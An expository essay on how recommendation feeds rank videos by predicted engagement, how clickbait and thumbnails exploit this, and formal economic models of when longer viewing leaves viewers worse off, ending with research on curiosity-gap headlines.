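# Recommendation Feeds, Clickbait and Video Thumbnails: Does What Holds Attention Match What Viewers Want?

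## What a feed optimises and what its viewers want

A recommendation feed is a list of videos or posts that a platform such as YouTube, TikTok or Instagram assembles individually for each user. Software orders the list by predicting which items that person will click, how long they will watch, and whether they will like, comment or share. This recorded behaviour is called engagement. People who make videos know that these predictions determine how many viewers they reach, so they design titles and thumbnails (the still images shown before a video is played) to attract clicks and hold attention. Some of these titles and thumbnails are clickbait, which attracts clicks by withholding, exaggerating or misstating what the video contains.

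People disagree about whether this arrangement serves viewers. If viewers do what they want, a feed that predicts their behaviour well should be full of things they want. Yet many people say they regret the time they spend on feeds. Weighing these two points requires knowing what the software computes and what it means to want something.

### From upload to the next prediction

YouTube ranks videos for each viewer when they open the app, using their watch history, the time of day and their device. When a creator uploads a video, YouTube sends notifications only to people who opted in. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, described this process in an interview covered by PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* (2026).

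*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system in which one model narrows a catalogue of millions of videos (YouTube now speaks of billions) to a few hundred candidates and a second model ranks them. To choose the candidates, according to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary that quotes the engineers at length, the software represents every video as a long list of numbers and averages the lists for the videos a person has watched. A neural network combines that average with the person's searches and location, and the system picks the videos whose numbers are closest to the result.

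Models that learn from past data favour old material, which puts new uploads at a disadvantage. The engineers corrected for this by giving the model the age of each training example and setting the age to zero when it made predictions. For new channels, Beaupré said, parts of the system match a video's topic to viewers' interests. If the system finds no interested audience, it stops showing the video.

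The ranking model scores the few hundred remaining videos on hundreds of features. The most important features describe how the viewer has interacted with the same video and similar ones before. If the clock video scores well, its title and thumbnail appear alongside others, and the viewer probably won't click on it. Beaupré said that even among a channel's own subscribers, the click-through rate (the share of people shown an item who click on it) is about 10% or less, but he gave no data for this.

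The platform records whether a viewer who clicks stays or leaves. The 2016 system treated an impression with a click as a positive training example, with the viewing time attached, and an impression without a click as a negative one. YouTube now tells creators that its system also learns from what viewers ignore or dismiss. These records train the next predictions, which determine what people see and so influence what they do. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that small early differences grow large as this loop repeats. The model also has no record of how viewers would have responded to videos they were never shown.

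### The basic score

The simplest score for a feed that ranks by viewing time multiplies two predictions:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{click}) \times E[\text{minutes watched} \mid \text{click}]$$

The product is the expected watch time per impression. If one in twenty people who see the clock video click on it, and those who click watch for six minutes on average, the score is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 minutes. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes the engineers as saying that YouTube's final ranking objective was generally a simple function of this quantity, and that they kept tuning the objective through live A/B tests (experiments that show different versions to randomly chosen people at the same time).

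YouTube's model estimated the product in one step, using weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which are clicked impressions divided by unclicked ones. If each click is weighted by the minutes watched after it, the odds become total minutes divided by unclicked impressions. With 1,000 impressions, 50 clicks and 300 minutes of viewing, the estimate is 300/950, or about 0.32, while the true average per impression is 300/1,000, or 0.30. The two are close as long as clicks are rare.

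The second factor is there because, as the engineers reported, ranking by click-through rate alone often promoted deceptive videos that people did not finish. YouTube had added watch time to its signals in 2012. Multiplying by minutes watched reduces the reward for a misleading thumbnail but does not remove it. If a lurid new thumbnail raises the clock video's click probability from 5% to 12%, but disappointed viewers lower the average watch time from six minutes to three, the score still rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

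The formula leaves out much that a viewer would care about. It treats every minute alike, and *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) objects that YouTube's 2016 model assumed a linear relation between watch time and interest, which may not hold. Watch time also depends on a video's length. Someone can spend only two minutes on a two-minute clip they love, but five on a dull lecture before giving up, so one later method compares videos only with others of similar duration. Missing clicks are also hard to interpret, since a thumbnail may lead someone to skip a video they would probably have enjoyed.

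*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which reports live experiments on YouTube, calls the existing ranking "myopic" because it scored items by immediate engagement. The researchers tried a version that also counts predicted engagement on later visits, giving less weight to those further off. This lengthens the time horizon, but both versions still score engagement. Neither has a term for whether the viewer was glad afterwards, or for what they would otherwise have done with the evening. The 2016 engineers said they modelled noisy behavioural signals because they rarely observed satisfaction.

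YouTube no longer describes its ranking this way. It lists likes, dislikes, "not interested" feedback and satisfaction surveys among its main signals. Beaupré said that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that the weights vary from person to person and moment to moment. Outsiders cannot check how much each signal counts. Viewing time is still a target elsewhere. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) describes a ranking method whose stated purpose is to raise revenue through viewing time.

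### Three senses of "want"

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's behaviour. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. A reflective preference is what the person would endorse wanting after thinking about it. Nobody can record a reflective preference directly. A survey answer is evidence of one, though a hasty star rating is weak evidence. Some behaviour is also evidence of one, such as deciding to delete an app, so the distinction between revealed and reflective preferences is not the same as the distinction between what people do and what they say.

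Pension enrolment illustrates this gap. In lecture slides, the economist Laibson (2010) gives participation rates for a typical American firm's retirement plan. About 40% of employees join when they have to sign up unprompted, 50% when the firm reduces the form to a tick-box, 70% when it requires everyone to choose, and 90% when it enrols everyone and lets them opt out. Each figure is a revealed preference. Laibson writes that equating what people do with what they ought to do is a philosophical position. A feed that plays the next video unless the viewer stops it also uses an opt-out default.

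In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) name five conditions that make choices a worse guide to people's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. Their evidence came from saving and investment, but feeds seem to meet at least three of the conditions, because autoplay makes choice passive, a thumbnail is marketing, and watching one more video tonight means less sleep.

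In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced terms for describing people who do what they want while wishing they did not want it. As lecture notes from Pomona College define them, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person has a second-order volition if they also want that first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt's example of someone with a second-order desire but no second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving, so as to understand his patients, but does not want to take the drug.

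Frankfurt then compared three kinds of addict. The unwilling addict wants not to want the drug, the willing addict is delighted to want it, and the one he calls a wanton has never considered whether he wants to want it. If three viewers with these attitudes each watched a feed for two hours, the platform might hold identical records for all of them. Each feels a first-order pull in the moment, which can be called an impulsive preference, whether or not they endorse it.

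Frankfurt was writing about free will rather than welfare, and it does not follow that the higher-order desire is always the better guide. A man may wish he preferred subtitled dramas only because his friends do, and still be right to watch comedies. The Pomona notes raise this doubt and the question of why one should stop at the second order when there could be a third or a fourth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later answered the regress by appealing to a person's satisfaction with their motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. That version suits viewers better because a person can endorse an evening of comedies simply by thinking it over and feeling no wish to change.

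Psychologists make a different distinction, between fast and slow choice. Kahneman (2012), in *Two Systems in the Mind*, describes System 1 as fast and automatic, and System 2 as slow, effortful and deliberate. He apologises for these labels, calling the systems "fictitious characters" with no distinctive location in the brain. Other researchers doubt the division itself. *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, a review of such theories, cites a brain-imaging study in which the same networks were active whether people judged emotional faces by intuition or by deliberation. *Emotion Beyond Bias* points out that careful recent versions of these theories no longer equate fast with emotion and slow with reason.

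The distinction still helps to explain why feeds might lean towards impulse. Kahneman observes in *Of 2 Minds* that people cannot help reading a word in a language they know. A title therefore begins to influence viewers before they decide anything. Lerman argues that quick reactions are more frequent and more alike from person to person than considered ones, which makes them easier to predict, so a model that learns from behaviour will favour them. She proposes this mechanism but does not measure it. But a fan who taps a favourite channel's new episode in half a second may still endorse the choice entirely, and Kahneman holds that fast thinking is usually right.

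### Deception, temptation and overstaying

*Deception* occurs when a video lacks what its title or thumbnail promised. YouTube's own account of its recommendations describes a case from 2011 in which a viewer looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on what appears to be match footage and gets a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer had a sound preference but acted on false information.

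*Temptation* occurs when a video delivers what it promised but the viewer would not have chosen it on reflection. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, 2024) models this by splitting an item's appeal into enrichment, its inherent value, and temptation, its instant appeal. Both affect what people choose, so a recommender that treats every choice as a sign of inherent value will count some temptation as enrichment.

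*Overstaying* occurs when viewers watch for longer than they wanted. They might approve of each video on its own and still wish they had stopped at ten o'clock. Better information about any one video would not fix this, because the problem is how much they watched.

Real cases mix deception, temptation and overstaying. The engineer who wrote YouTube's account admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, which could be temptation, overstaying or both. Beaupré describes a viewer who sits through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes, a case of deception causing overstaying. The distinction matters because the three failures affect the basic score differently. A deceived viewer often leaves early, and the lost minutes lower the score. A tempted viewer may watch to the end, and an overstaying viewer adds minutes. Replacing clicks with watch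 time therefore partly remedies deception but may make temptation and overstaying worse.

### Whether to trust the click or the answer

One view is that behaviour is the best evidence of what people want. YouTube's account gives the common-sense argument that people would not click on something they did not want to watch. Watching takes time and is recorded for every viewer, whereas answering a survey takes almost no time and only a few people respond. Survey respondents can also flatter themselves, for example by asking for documentaries when they watch pranks. Survey answers also call for caution because, according to Kahneman, people asked a hard question, such as how happy they are, tend to answer an easier one without noticing.

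Some evidence suggests that rankings built on behaviour benefit people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which consumers gained substantially, though unevenly, from personalised rankings compared with a uniform bestseller list. There is also a philosophical objection to looking for true preferences behind people's behaviour. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who treat a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. If no such agent exists, an engineer who "corrects" viewers' choices may be substituting his own taste for theirs.

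The opposing view is that people's behaviour in the moment is an unreliable guide to what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A well-meaning host who concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl may make things worse. They argue that bad feeds can arise without greed, because a platform that cared only about its users' happiness would make the same mistake if it inferred what they want from what they do. They still think behaviour can be informative, since a guest who empties the salad bowl may well want more salad. In their model, each person has an impulsive and a forward-looking self, and longer sessions do mean happier users when impulse plays no part.

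The objection about the inner agent need not defeat this position, which requires only that the same person chooses differently when informed, or when choosing for tomorrow, and on reflection stands by one of those choices over the other. Beshears and colleagues propose tests along these lines, including choices that people have to make actively and choices they make with better information. In a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008), they also give extra weight to choices made after long experience, and some weight to what people report about themselves.

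The claim that viewing behaviour shows what people want gains support if people who know exactly what a video contains, or who choose the evening's viewing that morning, pick much the same videos as the engagement ranking would have shown them. It also gains support if users of a feed built on survey answers are no happier and drift away. It loses support if people rate the videos the ranking promotes below those it demotes, or if people who cut back feel better and do not return to their old habits. Long sessions don't favour either side, because supporters and critics of the claim both expect them. Surveys full of regret are weak evidence against it, because people who flatter themselves would report regret too. Stronger evidence would be someone giving something up, unprompted, to limit their own future viewing, because this is behaviour and so counts even for those who distrust surveys.

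## Formal models: how longer viewing can leave viewers worse off

Kleinberg and colleagues turn their story of the party host and the crisps into a mathematical model to work out when longer viewing is good for viewers and when it is bad. They have no data on real viewers. They assume that the people running the platform mean well, as the host does, and ask how badly it can still go wrong.

### A session in two phases

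A viewer opens an app and watches items one after another. Four numbers describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the viewer's deliberate self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the viewer would otherwise do in the time one item takes, such as sleeping.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that deliberate interest continues.
- *p* is moreishness, the chance that an item pulls the viewer into the next one without a deliberate decision.

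The impulsive self reacts first. If an item appeals to it, the viewer continues to the next item. The deliberate self decides whether to stay only if the item does not appeal to the impulsive self.

The first phase lasts as long as deliberate interest does. Both selves would keep watching, so it doesn't matter which is in control. If interest continues after each item with probability q, it lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, or ten items when q = 0.9. Each item brings a net gain of v − W, because the viewer gives up W to watch it.

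The second phase begins when the viewer has had enough. Further items are now worth nothing to the deliberate self, and each still costs W. The viewer gets away at the first item that fails to pull them onward. That takes p/(1−p) extra items on average, and sometimes none at all, since the last item they wanted may itself fail to pull. Adding the two phases gives

$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

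$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the utility comes out negative, the viewer does not open the app, and both quantities are zero.

The table uses W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and varies the pull. The last row instead has no pull but longer-lasting interest.

| p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
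| 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0.9 | 0 (the viewer quits) | 0 |
| 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 7 |

Two of these feeds keep viewers for 14 items, but one leaves them with a utility of 1 and the other with a utility of 7. An A/B test of either feed against the original would show the same 40% rise in session length, so the platform couldn't tell from that number whether it had helped or harmed its viewers.

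The formula for session length does not include v, the value of an item. If every video improved, so that v rose from 1.5 to 2 while q stayed the same, utility would double from 5 to 10, but sessions would still average ten items. A platform that judged the improvement by session length would see no effect and might well drop it.

### Where chasing session length leads

A platform cannot set p, q and v directly. It picks videos with certain features, measures how session length changes, and picks more videos with the features that lengthened sessions. The outcome depends on which combinations of p, q and v the available videos have.

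If the videos differ only in pull, sessions lengthen as p rises, for as long as people keep opening the app. The platform therefore raises p to the highest value at which they still do, where their utility is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for any starting values that make the app worth opening. In the example, the platform settles on p = 5/6, and viewers would be just as well off without the app. If p rises any further, they leave altogether. The platform sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse without warning, and this is the model's explanation for heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

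More often, pull and value will rise together, since a funnier video is both harder to stop and more worth watching. If v = 1.5 + p, with q and W as before, some pull is good for the viewer. Utility peaks at about p = 0.68, where sessions run to 12 items and utility is 9.7, nearly double its value at p = 0. Beyond that point, the loss from overstaying grows faster than the gain from better videos. A platform that maximises session length raises p to 0.93, where sessions reach 24 items and utility is again zero. Early experiments on such a feed would show engagement and satisfaction rising together, which would encourage the platform to keep increasing pull.

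Engagement can also rise while utility falls when impulse plays no role. If the original feed (v = 1.5, q = 0.9) is replaced by one with v = 1.2 and q = 0.95, both with p = 0, sessions double from 10 items to 20, but utility falls from 5 to 4. This could happen when someone watches a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Even for people with perfect self-control, longer sessions therefore mean happier viewers only if the value of each item does not fall too far. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging feed differs from the best one only if it has higher pull, or less valuable items that hold interest longer.

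They also show that maximising engagement does little harm if no item has much pull and all items are of roughly equal value. If p never exceeds 0.05, every v lies within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best feed holds people for ten items, their bound limits the loss to about 1.1, compared with a utility of around 5. Nearly all of that 1.1 comes from the small differences in value, which add up over the session. The condition on value looks hard to meet on a site with billions of videos.

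### How a platform could find out

Session length cannot distinguish the cases, so the platform needs other information. It could ask people how long they had wanted to stay. On the feed with p = 0.8, they want ten items and watch fourteen. The gap of four equals p/(1−p), so the platform can calculate p from it. Eliminating this regretted viewing would be a poor goal, though. A person who never opens the app has none, and on the feed where pull and value rise together, the best setting still leaves about two unwanted items per session.

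Asking whether people are happier after longer sessions can be misleading as a test of how well a feed serves them. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a formula for the expected utility of a session given its length. On the feed with p = 0.8, it gives about −0.3 for ten items and 4.4 for thirty. Very long sessions on this feed happen mostly because deliberate interest lasted, so viewers would report being happiest after their longest sessions, even though the pull has removed four-fifths of the feed's value to them. If p were larger than q, the longest sessions would be the bad ones.

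Counting visitors also helps. Someone with a better alternative, say W = 1.2, gets a utility of 3 from the original feed but would be worse off visiting the one with p = 0.8. As pull increases, this person stops visiting, while those who still visit stay longer. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign, which a platform misses if it averages only over the people who visited.

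### Autoplay, breaks and rows of thumbnails

Autoplay raises p even when the videos stay the same, because it removes a moment when the deliberate self might have taken over. How much this lengthens viewing should depend on the material. If autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip far more than sessions of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

A suggested break does the opposite. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as an item with little pull and little value that leaves the viewer's interest intact, and they show that a mixed feed has the average p, q and v of its items. Suppose every tenth item is a break with no pull and no value that never satisfies anyone's interest. Utility then rises from 1 to about 1.3 on the feed with p = 0.8, but falls from 5 to 3.9 on the feed with no pull, where breaks only waste time. (This counts a break as taking as long as a video, which overstates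 the time lost.) If many people leave straight after a break, or a growing number of users switch breaks on for themselves, that is evidence that the feed was holding them against their wishes.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) assumes instead that interest declines with extended consumption, and treats breaks as a way to sustain engagement over the long term. On that view, a platform could want viewers to take breaks for its own benefit.

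When autoplay is off, the viewer has to choose the next video, which interrupts the impulse to keep watching. But the thumbnails can also trigger impulsive clicks. In an extension of the model, the viewer scans them in random order, immediately clicks any that appeals to impulse, and compares them properly only if none does. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering such a click, the viewer chooses deliberately 90% of the time with one thumbnail, but only 35% of the time with ten. A longer row also contains a better best option, so some number of thumbnails is best for the viewer, and a platform that maximises engagement will usually show more than that. There are exceptions, because viewers who expect to be drawn in become choosier about staying. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which showing more options than the engagement-maximising number would leave the viewer better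 off and watching less. They also note that YouTube with autoplay on avoids the interruption but still displays the thumbnails.

### Two assumptions about the viewer

All these utilities belong to the deliberate self. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat its preferences as the person's actual ones and impulse as an obstacle. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection to the idea of an inner rational agent applies here. Viewers who, on reflection, are content with their late-night comedies would not recognise the loss the model assigns to them.

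The result depends heavily on the value of the extra items, which the model sets at zero once deliberate interest has ended. If the four extra items on the p = 0.8 feed were worth 0.5 each, utility would be 3 instead of 1. If they were worth 1 each, as much as the alternative, overstaying would not leave the viewer worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues also work through a version in which value fades gradually from item to item, and viewers behave in much the same way, leaving if they get the chance once they are beyond a certain point. The sudden drop to zero is therefore only a convenience. The argument does require that people keep watching when, by their own standards, they have something better to do. Whether they do is an empirical question that cannot be settled by derivation.

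The other assumption is that viewers foresee their own lapses. They need not know p or q, but they must know accurately how a visit turns out on average, and they stay away if it isn't worth it. This is why utility never falls below zero in the model. Without this assumption, viewers can end up worse off. Suppose p is 0.9 but the viewer believes it is 0.8. They expect a utility of 1 and keep coming back, but they watch 19 items per visit and end each one with a utility of −4. They also no longer leave suddenly, so the platform loses the one signal that something is wrong. The assumption is not absurd, since people who open the same app every day have plenty of opportunity to learn how their visits go, but they can learn less from a feed that changes every week.

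In Anwar's model of enrichment and temptation, enrichment can stand for whatever the person wants to optimise, so the model does not depend on any claim about inner selves. It also describes which item people pick rather than how long they watch. A viewer picks the option, on or off the platform, with the highest weighted sum of enrichment and temptation. Suppose the viewer gives enrichment a weight of 0.3 and temptation 0.7. A documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 1 scores 3.1. Scrolling through another app, with enrichment 1 and temptation 6, scores 4.5, so the viewer ignores the documentary and gains 1 unit of enrichment. If the platform offers a decent film with 5 on both scales, it scores 5, so the viewer watches it and gains 5 units.

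A feed of only enriching items can therefore fail the people it is meant to improve. Anwar illustrates this with one of the paper's authors, who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix in its DVD days, returned it unwatched after four months, and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight. When the alternative to watching is more valuable, as for a student putting off exam revision, the best recommendation may be a dull one or none. In simulations and on a public set of film ratings, a recommender built on this model outperformed recommenders that ignored temptation. It relies on a further assumption, though a plausible one, that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it.

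### When creators respond to the ranking

In the models so far, the platform chooses from a fixed stock of videos, but in reality people make videos in order to be chosen. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game between creators who each produce one item and decide how much quality and how much "gaming" to put into it. Both raise engagement, but quality makes the item better for the viewer, while gaming makes it worse and takes less effort for the same gain in engagement. Viewers refuse any item that isn't worth their time, and the platform shows each viewer the most engaging of the items that are.

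A simple version has these ingredients:

- The viewer's utility is quality − gaming + 1, so an item made with no effort at all is worth 1.
- Engagement is quality + gaming.
- The creator's cost is quality + 0.1 × gaming.
- Being shown is worth 1 to the creator.

A creator who wants more engagement starts with gaming, because it costs a tenth as much as quality. The viewer's utility falls to zero at a gaming level of 1. Beyond that, the creator has to add a unit of quality for each extra unit of gaming, or the viewer will leave. An item with gaming of 1.5 therefore has quality of 0.5. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so no creator will spend more than that, which caps gaming at about 1.82 and quality at about 0.82. Creators choose randomly among these combinations, because a rival could slightly outdo any predictable choice.

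Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all viewers have the same tolerance for gaming, the best-made items in the whole pool also have the most gaming. When tolerance varies, this holds within each group of viewers that creators might target, but not necessarily across all groups. The result would explain why carefully made videos so often have lurid thumbnails. Their makers can use such thumbnails because the videos are good enough to make up for them.

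Making gaming harder lowers quality in this game, because the creator still needs gaming to win and has less effort left for quality. If gaming took no effort, the quality cap in the example would be 1. With the effort required for gaming set at 0.1, the cap is 0.82, and at 0.5 it is 0.33. The average quality that viewers consume also falls. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might do better to publish how they rank content, so that creators waste less effort working it out.

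That advice has limits. The theorem covers only gaming that remains easier than quality. In the example, a penalty heavy enough to make gaming harder than quality would leave creators with no reason to use it, so this is an argument against weak penalties more than against penalties in general. The theorem also assumes that viewers are alike. When they fall into N clearly separate groups, each creator aims at one group, can win only about 1/N of the audience, and invests accordingly. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases of this kind in which the quality viewers consume is at most 1/N even when gaming takes no effort, compared with two-thirds if the platform could rank by quality itself. In such cases, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would.

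*After One-Click Video* (2026) uses a toy model of mass-produced videos and is more pessimistic about what happens when gaming is easy. In the model, platforms show each new video to a small trial audience, and some producers tune the cover and first three seconds to pass that trial. If the amount of new material triples and all the additions just pass, good videos make up only about 7% of the top pool. The result differs from that of the creators' game because viewers there turn down anything not worth watching, so creators who game must also provide quality, whereas this trial responds only to the cover and the opening.

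Engagement ranking can also leave viewers worse off than showing them items at random. When gaming is free, creators who compete for engagement add gaming until the viewer's utility is zero. If the platform picked at random, creators would gain nothing from gaming or quality, so they would make no effort, and viewers would get a utility of 1, the value of an effortless item. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random selection is better for viewers whenever viewers are alike and effortless items have positive value. If effortless items have zero or negative value, both methods leave viewers with zero utility. With two groups of viewers, either method can be better. In the cases they construct, engagement ranking is better when the groups have fairly similar tolerance for gaming and worse when their tolerance differs widely. The 
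assumption that effortless items have positive value is crucial, and it may hold for a photo from a friend, but most of what has ever been uploaded to YouTube would be unwatchable for any given person.

To check whether quality and gaming rise together, Immorlica and colleagues used data from an audit of Twitter in which 1,730 people answered questions about tweets from their personalised and chronological feeds. They used readers' ratings of how angry the author seemed, from 0 to 4, as a stand-in for gaming, and the number of favourites for quality. The rank correlation between the two, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For political tweets, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.14 respectively, and for non-political tweets, 0.05 and indistinguishable from zero.

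The correlations are weak, and Immorlica and colleagues suggest that different people's anger ratings may not be comparable. A bigger problem is the use of favourites to stand in for quality. Favourites are themselves a form of engagement, so the same pattern would appear if angry tweets attracted more favourites regardless of quality. The correlations were also positive for many other emotions, including pleasant ones, which suggests that emotional tweets are popular in general. The data are compatible with the theory but provide only a very weak test of it.

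The game also leaves out deception. Viewers in it know what an item is worth to them before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The link between gaming and quality depends on this assumption, because creators provide quality only to stop viewers from refusing the item. If viewers discovered the gaming only after clicking, a creator could get the click with a false thumbnail and no quality at all. For YouTube, Immorlica and colleagues reinterpret refusal as quitting the platform, which gives creators some reason to provide quality. But when a viewer quits over one misleading video, every creator on the site loses that viewer, and the one responsible bears little of the total loss. The results fit tempting and sensational material better than they fit deceptive videos like the bedroom pundit's, which passed for Wimbledon highlights.

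### What it costs to steer the feed

A viewer who dislikes what the feed has become can ignore certain videos until the system learns, rather than quit. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how much patience this takes. In the model, a user deliberately decides whether to start an item, but impulse determines how long they stay with it. The platform observes which items people start and updates its estimate of what sort of user each person is.

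Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer keeps this person listening longer, so the platform favors the singer. Other users do want the singer, as does this one on a free evening. Suppose people listen to the singer for ten minutes at a time and to calm music for four. For the platform to gain more by offering calm music, the listener must accept the singer less than 40% of the time, so that offering the singer yields fewer than four minutes on average. Each refusal leaves the listener with nothing to listen to for a while, in exchange for better suggestions later.

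When enough other users share the listener's taste, the system is easy to steer. When they are rare, refusing pays only for people who look far enough ahead. Write r(b) for the reward from the item the person prefers on reflection and r(a) for the reward from the tempting one. The number of interactions over which they must plan has to exceed

$$\frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

If the tempting item is half as rewarding as the better one, people who plan over more than two interactions will decline it. If it is 80% as rewarding, they need to plan over more than five, and at 95%, more than twenty. People with shorter horizons accept whatever the platform offers, and their behaviour then confirms its guess about what they want. So the hardest feeds to correct are those filled with things nearly as good as what the person wanted. People also lose little by accepting each such item, which may be why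 many never try to correct their feeds.

A button for registering disinterest can help. Clicking it takes a little effort and fans of the singer have no reason to do so, so a click identifies the listener as someone who wants calm music. The listener can then keep playing the singer some of the time without being mistaken for a fan. With rewards of 1 and 0.8, the same ten and four minutes, and a click whose effort subtracts 0.02 from the reward, the necessary horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5.

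Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each item will be and that the platform correctly infers their strategies and responds to the click. The second assumption is doubtful for any real "not interested" button, since outsiders cannot see how much it affects recommendations. The model also assumes that the deliberate self makes every decision to start an item. If a thumbnail can make someone click without that self's consent, as in the extension by Kleinberg and colleagues, the person will sometimes fail to refuse, and the true burden is heavier than the formula gives.

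### Return visits as evidence of value

The remaining possibility is to look for behaviour that impulse affects less. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose return visits. They suggest that a gripping but worthless session may bring someone back within hours, whereas a worthwhile one keeps bringing them back for much longer.

They express this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. The rate at which a person opens the app at time *t* is

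$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t'<t}\left(\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right)$$

Here μ is the person's background rate of visits, and the sum runs over their past visits at times *t′*. Each past visit adds two boosts to the rate. The first, of size α₁, reflects how moreish the session was and fades at the rate β₁. The second, of size α₂, reflects how useful it was and fades more slowly, at the rate β₂. In the main simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time less than 2% of the first boost is left, compared with 37% of the second. Both sizes depend on which items the person saw. By comparing what people saw with when they came back, the platform can estimate a person's taste for useful items separately from their taste for moreish ones, and rank items only by their taste for useful ones.

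Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the boost from usefulness from the boost from pull if the two fade at different rates. In simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible utility. Ranking by engagement, which they modeled as a mixture of usefulness and pull, achieved about half that utility once the two tastes were even slightly opposed. When both boosts faded at the same rate, the method could no longer tell them apart.

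These simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes people do, so the results show that the estimation works, but not whether the model fits real people. The method also needs a lot of data. The test of different fading rates used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user, which someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would reduce the data needed from each person but treat them all as one person. The proof also requires that what people see does not depend on when they visited before, and a feed that learns from every visit constantly violates that condition.

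The most serious difficulty is habit, because Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of the model. If someone checks an app every morning for years without getting anything from it, the model will attribute those visits to the slow-fading term and the platform will count them as value. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention go together, and they expect return visits to be a better guide to value than engagement on average. That is a more modest claim than the one they prove for simulated users. They also point out that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making each session moreish enough to bring people back the next day, so a count of visits is not a safe target either.

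Habit is less likely to explain a payment than a visit. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026), a study of polarising content at a news publisher, reports that articles that win clicks, reading time and shares can erode the trust that leads readers to subscribe and stay subscribed. An editor there can compare what people clicked on with what they were willing to pay for. Most viewers of a free, advertising-funded feed never pay for it, so its operator needs other evidence that they value it.

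## Randomised tests of headlines: what wins the click

Immorlica and colleagues assume that creators can attract attention without making an item better. Rewriting a headline is an easy way to do this, because the article stays the same. Publishers have run tens of thousands of randomised tests to find which wording attracts the most clicks, and the best-known style they tried appeals to readers' curiosity.

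### Why part of an answer attracts more than none

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people perceive a gap in what they know. To perceive a gap, they must already know something about the subject. Take an invented news story with three possible headlines:

- *Full:* "Library book returned 63 years late with a bus ticket still inside"
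- *Partly withheld:* "Library book returned 63 years late. Look what was still inside"
- *Almost wholly withheld:* "Nobody thought this would ever come back"

The full headline leaves readers little to wonder about. The partly withheld one gives them a specific question that they can expect one click to answer. Readers of the vaguest version can't tell whether the story is about a book, a comet or flared trousers, so they have no specific question in mind. As *Piquing Curiosity* summarises the theory, people become more curious as they feel closer to the answer, but a very large gap in their knowledge overwhelms them.

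Experiments broadly support this. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) cites a trivia study in which people were most curious when they were about 50% confident of their answer, and less curious when they had no idea or were nearly sure. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (2026), participants took a short test on each chapter of an article and then chose whether to read that chapter. Before choosing, some saw how much they had got wrong. Among people who had answered a third of the questions correctly, those who saw their result were more likely to read on. Both groups knew equally little, so the difference came from noticing the gap in their knowledge.

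The feeling of deprivation ends once the information gap closes, however trivial the answer. Readers feel the gap before they click but find out only afterwards whether the answer was worth having, so a headline with a worthless answer can attract as many clicks as one with a good answer. Loewenstein lists impulsivity, transience and a tendency to disappoint among the features of curiosity that earlier theories had failed to explain.

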